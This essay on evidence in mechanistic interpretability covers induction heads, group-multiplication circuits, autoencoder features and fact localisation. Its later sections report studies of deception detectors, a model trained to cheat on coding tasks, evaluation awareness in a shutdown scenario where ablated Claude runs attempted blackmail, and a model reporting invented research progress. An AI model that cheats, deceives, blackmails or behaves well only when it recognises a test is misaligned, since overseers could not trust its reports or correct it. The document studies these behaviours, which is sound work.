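Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability without known mechanisms to inventing a microscope lens without ever looking at a familiar shape through it. The philosopher Ian Hacking used almost the same example in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) to explain why we trust microscopes. Technicians draw a grid with labelled squares, shrink it photographically and make a tiny metal copy. Through a microscope, we see the grid and labels they drew. Van Fraassen objected that this assumes the shrinking worked. InterpBench raises a similar worry, because replacing activations with zeros revealed effects outside the planted circuits.

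Hacking's other argument works even for objects we didn't make. Small dark spots in blood platelets appear in the same places under electron and fluorescence microscopes. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

Checking interpretability methods against each other works only if they would go wrong in different ways, and many would not. Activation patching and attribution patching both depend on the choice of replacement values. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all look for directions, so they could all miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly. If none of them finds such a variable, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Reading the weights is a more independent check, as it was for the curve detectors, because it doesn't require choosing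 test inputs or replacement values.

The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that calibration could settle a serious dispute. In *Changing Order* (1985) he described Joseph Weber's 1969 claim to have detected gravitational waves with a large metal bar. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector was good, they needed to know whether it should find waves, but they could learn that only from a good detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Critics tried to escape it by sending electrical pulses of known strength into the bars, and their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses.

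Interpretability has its own version of this circle. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when a language model adds two numbers. The methods they used did no better than chance on one model and only slightly better on another. They say the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't detect. Arad and colleagues report that more flexible, non-linear methods have since improved results in this part of the benchmark. But flexible methods can also appear to find variables that aren't there.

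The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin thought Collins had overstated how hard the regress was to escape. Weber's critics had also tried his method of analysis on their own data and still found no waves, so their conclusion didn't depend entirely on whether the pulses were realistic. Interpretability researchers can similarly vary what they plant. They could put the same carry variable into several networks, storing it as a direction in some and non-linearly in others, with and without backups, and include networks that add without it. If a method could distinguish these cases, its failure to find a carry variable in an ordinary model would be much more believable. If every linear method missed the non-linear versions, the fact that they all found no carry variable in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that it had none.

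## What became of hypotheses that were accepted early

Ordinary networks have no planted mechanisms to check hypotheses against, but other researchers have had several years to test some of the field's early hypotheses about them. Olah and colleagues argued that a bold claim is worth stating even if it later proves false. Whether it was also wise to accept such claims depends partly on what happened to them. The four hypotheses below were influential, and later work corrected or narrowed each one.

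### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

If you give a language model a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, it will often reply with its French translation. The model has learned the task from the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning comes from one kind of attention head, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the head attends to the word that followed "Mrs" last time and makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on an earlier head that records, at each word, what the previous word was. The rule works for any pair of words, including random ones, so the induction head isn't using a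 memorised list.

The hypothesis went well beyond copying. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads also match words that are merely similar, and that they "might constitute the mechanism" for most in-context learning in large models. They gave six arguments, based on 34 models:

1. In-context learning improves abruptly early in training, just as induction heads form. Models with one layer can't form the heads, and they improve very little.
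2. A change of design that lets one-layer models form induction heads also gives them the improvement.
3. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. In a model with 13 billion weights, some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns.
5. In small models, the weights explain how the heads work, and the same mechanism could plausibly handle more abstract patterns.
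6. Large and small models look alike on these measurements, so the mechanism is probably the same.

Olsson and colleagues also graded their evidence by the size and type of model:

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
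| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" included no ablations for its full-scale models, and it described a serious rival explanation. Models may learn to combine heads across layers in general at the point in training when in-context learning abruptly improves, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

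Olsson and colleagues chose a measure of in-context learning that caused trouble later. They compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, which shows how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones. They knew that many people used the term for few-shot learning, which means performing a task after seeing a few examples. They preferred the broader measure because it didn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they thought the two were correlated on average.

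Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that different heads drive the two. They compared induction heads with the heads behind function vectors in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. A function vector is a compact summary of a task, such as naming a country's capital, that researchers can extract from certain heads and add to another run of the model. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts that illustrate a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. A head scores highly if this helps the model recover the right answer.

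Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the strongest induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. That result alone would have seemed to confirm the hypothesis. But heads with high induction scores also tend to have fairly high function-vector scores, and vice versa, so they repeated the experiment and spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced it a lot. On the older measure of in-context learning, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap shrank as models grew.

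Some of this result follows from how Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads. They picked function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, and induction heads for where they attend in random text. They used separate tasks for choosing heads and for testing them, but a head that matters for one set of few-shot tasks will probably matter for another, so the importance of function-vector heads is less surprising. The selection method doesn't explain why the induction heads mattered so little, since in seven of the 12 models no head was in the top 2 per cent on both measures.

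Olsson and colleagues' claim about loss has partly held up, but the conclusion many readers drew from it about few-shot learning has not. Induction heads may still matter for how models learn to learn. In the Pythia models they appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appear after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out behaving like induction heads, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training could test this. Their categories may also change, because *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", whose output it says we can think of as function vectors.

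Intervention alone would not have caught the error, because the uncontrolled ablation gave the expected answer. Comparing explanations would have been hard in 2022, since *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* appeared only in 2023. The easiest safeguard would have been to measure few-shot accuracy alongside the loss before treating the two as the same thing. Jermyn and Olah, the corresponding author of the 2022 paper, later complained about metrics that nobody had shown to be connected to the property of interest. Readers could also have relied on the table of grades, which gave good reason to accept the claim for small models without MLP layers and much less reason for large models.

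### Three accounts of how small networks multiply

Two teams disagreed about what certain neural networks compute, even though the networks were small enough for researchers to examine every weight. The networks learn to combine members of a group. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. Both teams worked on S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order.

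*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. S₃, the group of six rearrangements of three objects, is a small example. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the rearrangements are the triangle's symmetries: leaving it alone, turning it by 120 or 240 degrees, or flipping it over one of three lines. A 2 × 2 matrix ρ can describe each symmetry, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined move. The trace of the matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for leaving the triangle alone, −1 for either turn and 0 for any flip.

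To combine a and b, the network gives every candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where ρ(c)⁻¹ undoes c. Suppose a and b are both turns of 120 degrees. If c is a turn of 240 degrees, undoing c exactly cancels their combined effect, and the score is 2. The other turn and leaving the triangle alone both score −1, and the flips score 0. The right answer always wins, because it is the only candidate whose undoing brings the triangle back to where it started.

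Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. In their main S₅ network, the account's predicted scores explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output. Removing the activity corresponding to the main matrix product raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing what the account treats as noise left performance the same or improved it. They checked networks trained on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this algorithm.

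*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same setup and came to a different conclusion. The input to each neuron took only a few distinct values, and all the rearrangements that produced the same value had something in common, such as moving a particular object to a particular place. Mathematicians call these sets of rearrangements cosets.

We can build such a neuron for S₃. Suppose we apply b first and then a. Rearrangement b moves object 1 to some place j, and a moves whatever is in some place k to place 3, so object 1 ends up in place 3 exactly when j = k. A neuron that receives k from one input and −j from the other computes k − j, which is zero only when j = k. The network replaces negative sums with zero, so it also needs a partner neuron that computes j − k. Other neurons do the same for other objects and places, and their outputs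 together identify the result.

Stander and colleagues also tested this account with interventions. Flipping the sign of one input destroyed the network's performance, but flipping both left it intact, as we would expect if the neurons work by cancelling one input against the other. Two teams had now explained the same kind of network differently, and both had support from interventions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the Wu who replied to Makelov), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team was right about individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. The triangle shows how both could be right. Instead of numbering the places 1, 2 and 3, we can tilt the triangle and use each corner's height above or below the triangle's centre. As long as the three heights differ, height(k) − height(j) is still zero only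 when j = k, so the neuron still tests for a coset. The heights also come from the matrices that move the triangle's corners, as the other account requires.

Neither account implies this by itself. The coset account would allow any three different numbers, such as 1, 2 and 10, which can't be the heights of the corners because they don't add up to zero. The matrix account would allow neurons whose input varies within a coset.

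For S₅, the three corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of points. This explained why the networks learned one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The second set needs at least ten points instead of five, so its circuit needs 100 neurons.

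Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs of a minimum accuracy, which they tested on 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum of 0 per cent for every network. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee because it treated the multiplication step as a black box. The combined account gave a minimum of nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the others, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Many of the networks with a minimum of zero turned out not to fit the account, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100. They also warn that a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, since some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

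They also repeated the coset interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no smaller groups inside it from which to form useful cosets, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. The interventions had much the same effects anyway:

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
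| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |

The interventions were therefore not a severe test, and running this null control would have revealed the problem before anyone accepted the account. Stander and colleagues had also treated the two accounts as rivals, when the best conclusion was to accept part of each. Schupbach says comparisons between explanations should sometimes end this way.

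*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) is a later theoretical study of whether training leads networks to the basic matrix representations of a group. According to its title, training provably does, which would support the part of the first account that has held up best.

### Are autoencoder features the network's own units?

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a group at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model and found thousands of features that were much easier to interpret than the model's 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Neither paper claimed to have a complete list of features,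 and the first reported that features split into narrower ones as the autoencoder grew. Still, it was tempting to go further and treat the features as the units the network uses to compute.

Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether the features found by sparse autoencoders are basic units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. Lin and Liu report that about a third of the larger one's features were absent from the smaller one. This alone is only weak evidence against the idea, because a smaller autoencoder has room for fewer features. In a second experiment, they trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, and many broke down into simpler ones, which basic units shouldn't do. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down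 into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose repeated the training of an autoencoder, changing only the random numbers with which training begins. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. A difference in the level of detail can't easily explain this, since the autoencoders were the same size. The model may have many more real features than one autoencoder can hold, with each run finding a different selection, but then no single run would list all the network's units. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a universal inventory.

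The evidence from 2026 has mostly made it harder to defend the strong claim that the features autoencoders find are a network's natural parts. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders score nearly as well as ordinary ones, and Fel and colleagues found that curve detectors read from a continuous shape, which a list of separate directions describes badly. But a feature can be useful for changing a network's behavior without being one of its natural parts. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude said, and this remains true even if another autoencoder would have divided the same activity differently. Lin and Liu therefore go too far when they conclude that attributing causal effects to individual features is unjustified if there is no canonical set of them.

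Training a second autoencoder from a different random start is a simple way to catch this error. The 2023 group did something similar when it compared features from two separately trained copies of its small model and found that many matched. As with induction heads, a result that looked sound in a small model poorly predicted results in larger ones.

### Where a model keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where language models store facts. Their method, causal tracing, starts with a prompt that a model completes correctly, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in. They add noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer favours "Seattle". Then they restore the original activity at one place in the network at a time and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

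For many facts, some of the largest effects were in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues inferred that these layers store the facts. They then devised ROME, a method that edits the weights of one such layer, and used it to make models give new answers, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The models also gave the new answers when the prompts were rephrased, which seemed to confirm that these layers store the facts.

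In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where causal tracing finds the largest effect for that fact, as would be expected if tracing shows where the fact is stored. They found almost no relationship. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of the tracing results for the fact in question. When they tried several other definitions of a successful edit, tracing helped predict success under one of them, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

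This doesn't refute the tracing results, which concern how activity carries a fact through the network when it answers normally. An edit elsewhere might override the stored fact without changing it. Hase and colleagues undermined the inference that a fact was stored in a layer because editing that layer changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues later suggested how such an edit could succeed. A swap that works through a dormant route corresponds to a small change to the weights, so editing a layer can produce a new answer even if the layer doesn't hold the old one.

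Later evidence on whether an edit's location matters has been more mixed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example in which edits at a proposed location seemed to be strong evidence for it, but the best possible edits at random locations worked just as well. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) reports that edits were more robust when they targeted components identified by a detailed analysis of how the model looks facts up. Location may therefore affect whether an edit lasts, even if it has little effect on whether the edit works at first.

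Someone who judged ROME by its usefulness could reasonably have accepted it as an editing tool, and Hase and colleagues didn't show otherwise. Accepting the claim about where facts are stored required a control in which the researcher also edits places that tracing did not pick out. If those edits work equally well, the success of an edit is not evidence of where the fact is stored.

### Why four cases are not an error rate

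These cases are included because later researchers corrected them, so they don't show how often early hypotheses fail. To calculate that, we would also need to know how many hypotheses researchers accepted in the same period. The account of curve detectors was just as bold, and its main claim has held up.

The known outcomes are also skewed toward famous hypotheses, which are retested more often. Several teams retested induction heads because so many people relied on them, while a claim about an obscure neuron may be wrong without anyone ever checking. We would also have to decide what counts as an error. All four hypotheses were partly right, so all four would be errors under a strict definition and possibly none under a lenient one.

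A single case can still show that a kind of evidence is unreliable. In the networks that add modulo 53, a whole set of interventions came out as predicted even though the explanation was impossible. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to retest a random sample of published claims, using criteria fixed in advance.

### Rerunning the work and reviewing it afterwards

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that could reduce the work of such retesting. Reviewers usually read only a paper's text, but this system, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, also runs the code. It checks whether the conclusions match the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

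Researchers tested the system on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20, ten by replicating published studies and ten by working on open questions, and people produced the other ten. More than 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80 per cent had a mismatch between claims and evidence or a similar problem. The system found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found, plus 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the experts more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for versions that could not run the code.

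These figures don't give an error rate for the field either. AI agents produced most of the sample, and many of the failures were missing software packages or mismatched array sizes, which can stop code from running without making the conclusions false. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each piece of research. The system also counted a check as failed if it failed in any of three runs, which makes it more likely to find extra problems. The comparison between versions is more convincing, and is a good reason not to trust an automated reviewer that only reads the paper.

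Rerunning code would probably not have caught the errors in the four cases, because the original results were mostly sound and the mistakes were in interpreting them. Even testing on a new model could mislead. A checker who tried the coset interventions on addition modulo 53 would have found that the results carried over, and might have counted this in the explanation's favour without noticing that the explanation can't apply there.

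That kind of criticism often comes after publication and outside formal papers. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that it is scattered among blog comments, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers rarely find it. They propose a shared platform for "continuous reviewing", where researchers could post replications, negative results and partial findings at any time and debate guidelines that anyone could later revise. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If later work refuted an assumption, the platform would warn everyone following the claim. This could have alerted people whose work relied on induction heads as the explanation of few-shot learning.

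Their main example is the dispute over group multiplication, which they attribute to inconsistent methods that made the two studies impossible to compare. But according to Wu and colleagues, all three teams used the same task and network design, and the third made progress by finding structure in the weights that the others had overlooked. Standard procedures would have helped with the missing null control, but probably not with finding that structure.

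Lan and colleagues don't want their guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct. They also concede that the platform depends on active users they haven't yet recruited. If they recruit them, the platform's replications and negative results could help researchers estimate how often accepted claims fail, as long as people test ordinary claims there as well as famous ones.

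## Acting on claims about deception and awareness that nothing can yet confirm

Researchers can count how often accepted claims fail only if they can recognise a failure. They could do this with the small networks that combine rearrangements. It is much harder with the claims that matter most for safety, such as that a direction in a language model signals an intention to deceive, or that a model has recognised a test. People disagree about which cases deserve these labels, so there are no agreed examples to score a detector against, and developers have to decide whether to release their models without them.

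### What counts as an example of deception?

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised an early version of the problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested two methods that use a model's activations to detect whether it represents a statement as true. Neither generalised well. For example, probes that did well on simple statements did badly on statements containing "not". They also warned that a probe may detect some other property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed.

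Truth is easier to check than lying or deception, since we can look up facts such as whether Paris is in France. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and whether it is deceptive depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

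Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be in between. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Some models in deception research may be like the dog. Researchers fine-tuned one to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, and it seems unlikely that this model wants Alice to believe anything in particular.

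A model may also be writing fiction. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret agent who knows about an incident at the facility it guards. The President asks whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would mark the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real, partly because it often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written such prompts.

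Even a wrong answer that the model could have got right may not be a lie. In an early version of another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, adds that the right answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained itself. In one case it wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which it would not have disclosed if it were trying to deceive the user.

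Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But Gemini dropped its MASK characters almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. So "I am Qwen" might be an honest mistake, even though Gemini gives its real name in other conversations.

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes with a narrower definition. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that labels a reply a lie if the model was told to deceive and then wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. This makes each reply clear to label, but a detector that scores well might have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to answer wrongly, rather than deception. The definition also assumes that the instruction did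 not change the model's beliefs.

Role-play causes problems for existing detectors as well as for definitions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested whether eight published probes would flag the falsehoods. Many did not do so reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. A probe may appear to detect lies when it is only distinguishing a conspiracy theorist from an ordinary assistant.

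Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can usually label the response deceptive with little doubt. But if they rely on this method, they will label deceptive responses as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs, which Cooney had confirmed from the models' chains of thought. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. A language model that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies). Cooney attributes the language model's success partly to having selected models whose beliefs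 were readable in the chain of thought.

### Do "fake" and "fraud" reveal an intention?

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented a new way of reading activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. Activity along the direction for "fake" makes the model more likely to say "fake", now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. To read an activation h, they calculate

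lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)),

where J estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last one, norm rescales the result, W_U turns it into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is a ranked list of words.

The team applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. One prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers. In a version of the model without this training, the lens's top words included "code" and "request". In the trained versions, they included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", though nothing in the prompt suggested cheating. The team concluded that the model represented deceptive intent as it began to answer.

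The readings could plausibly reflect what the model had read about rather than what it intended to do. The first stage of training used documents that described ways to cheat, and the words were already prominent after that stage, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. However, the signal grew during reinforcement learning and shrank after safety training, which fits the team's label of "deceptive intent" somewhat better than this explanation. A useful control would be to train a model on the same documents and then teach it to report cheating. If "secretly" and "fraud" still appeared when it wrote honest code, the label would be wrong.

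### Did the model recognise the test?

The J-lens also produced evidence about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings early in the prompt. The model's reasoning described the scenario as a test in 71 per cent of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers ablated the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

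They inferred that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour but not the only one, because the model still refused in most of the ablated runs and often gave ethical reasons. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, one of the commentators and a co-author of the paper on deception detectors, proposed what he called a boring hypothesis, that the ablation may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "test". A model that has just written "this is a test" will probably continue differently from one that hasn't, whatever it represented beforehand.

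Nanda still expects that some of the effect is real, because the intact model didn't attempt blackmail in any of the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If leaving out the words were enough to produce blackmail at the ablated model's rate of 7 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 52 independent runs would be about 2 per cent. This check is rough because the runs came from just six prompts. The experiment also compared the ablated model with the intact one, so it would help to know what happens after ablating 28 unrelated words. Anthropic's earlier experiment, which subtracted a direction associated with tests, leaves a similar doubt.

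Anthropic's team also turned the readings into a score for evaluation awareness, which compares the prominence of "fictional" and "simulation" with that of a hundred unrelated words. They checked the score against natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. In about 85 per cent of comparisons, the score was higher at a position the autoencoders had flagged than at one they hadn't. But nobody has confirmed that the autoencoders are accurate, and Nanda points out that both methods may depend on the same structure in the model's vocabulary.

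A better check is to compare the score with whether a conversation was really a test, which the researchers know. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use, the average score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, and significantly on eight. However, only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. The score could also reflect an artificial style of writing, which a model might represent without representing that it is being tested.

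The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, describes a case with firmer evidence. An automated auditor gave the model fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. The later J-lens readings included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which matched the fact that the search results were fake. It is reasonable to accept that the model represented the results as suspicious, but the claim that it left them out for this reason is a separate, causal one.

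### A planted thought

Researchers can partly check a model's report about its activations when they have planted what it is supposed to notice. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers told models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations. On some trials they added the pattern for a concept, and on control trials they added nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept, which in one example was text in capital letters.

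Correctly naming an injected concept is weak evidence that a model noticed anything. The model is unlikely to name the right concept by guessing, but adding the pattern for a word may simply make the model more likely to say it. Opus 4.1 gave stronger evidence when it reported an injection immediately, before it had written anything about the concept, because it could not have worked out the answer from its own text.

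Gurnee's team later found part of the mechanism. They used the weights to pick out the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at passing on J-lens directions. Ablating these heads cut the rate at which a model reported injected concepts from 54 to 9 per cent, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

Researchers can check a model's report of whether a thought was injected and which concept it was, but not its description of what the injection was like. Opus 4.1 called one injected thought "overly intense", and the researchers warn that such details may be embellishments prompted by the question. In a follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model reads in its prompt that the experimenter can inject thoughts "into your mind" and will do so on half the trials, so it already has the vocabulary for a vivid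 report.

We can therefore accept that some models sometimes report planted concepts correctly. Trusting a model's report about a state that nobody planted, such as an intention to deceive, is a further step. Weber raised the same kind of doubt about the artificial pulses his critics used to test gravitational-wave detectors.

### A privileged set or a workspace?

The workspace paper's main claim is broader than any of these. According to global workspace theory, information in the brain becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to many specialised processes. Gurnee's team argues that J-lens directions play a similar role in language models, but takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

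The experiments do show that these directions have unusual effects. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model's activations while it read a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish. When the team ablated the strongest J-lens directions across many layers, accuracy on questions that require several silent steps of reasoning fell to nearly zero, but scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

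In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers accept that some representations, which they call a privileged set, are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are not yet convinced that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. A workspace as the theory describes it would also have to connect separate modules and send its contents to all of them. They suggest that the representations may instead have become available in several unrelated ways. The J-lens picks out directions with large effects on the output, so we should expect these directions to influence many parts of the network even if they have little else in common.

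Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, called the finding a landmark. But they objected that the draft hadn't demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee's team then blended the representations of two countries in varying proportions. Activity in the early layers changed smoothly with the proportions, but from layer 38 it switched sharply to one country or the other. This is a good example of a theory leading to a new test, though Dehaene and Naccache still list large differences between the model and the brain.

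Nanda and two students tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They reproduced some, including those on translation, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. They may have failed because of mistakes or because the model was weaker. Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory and that the J-lens partly reveals it. He expects the lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

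Less careful wording can turn this into a stronger claim. In its public summary, Anthropic wrote that without the workspace Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In the paper, the damage varied with the task and the strength of the ablation, and the model kept much more of its mathematical ability when it could write out its steps. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is right that the result neither demonstrates subjective experience nor rules it out.

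### Who should decide that the evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

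Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves, because one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and the two uses would require different standards for accepting that it is free of live virus. Similarly, a J-lens reading of "fraud" might be enough reason to read a transcript but not to cancel a release.

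Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 70 per cent confident of a claim is not the same as accepting a further claim about it. But Heather Douglas made the objection harder to avoid by pointing to choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. In her best-known example, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which tumours were malignant. Counting the borderline cases as malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous.

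Labels for deception involve the same kind of choice. A detector that does not flag Gemini's secret agent has missed a case if we count the agent as deceptive, but is correct if we count it as fiction. The detector's error rate depends on this decision, and so does any probability calculated from the error rate. Douglas did not mean that scientists may choose whichever label gives the result they want. Researchers can still follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting how the probability changes when they classify the borderline cases the other way.

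### One per cent to inspect, 99 per cent to certify

Suppose that a model is deceptive with probability p. Inspecting it further costs a if it turns out to be honest, and failing to inspect it costs b if it is deceptive. We measure both costs against the right choice, which we count as costing nothing. The expected cost of inspecting is then (1 − p)a, and the expected cost of not inspecting is pb. Inspecting is better when

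p > a / (a + b).

If a is 1 and b is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent, so a "deception" label with a 2 per cent chance of being right would justify an inspection.

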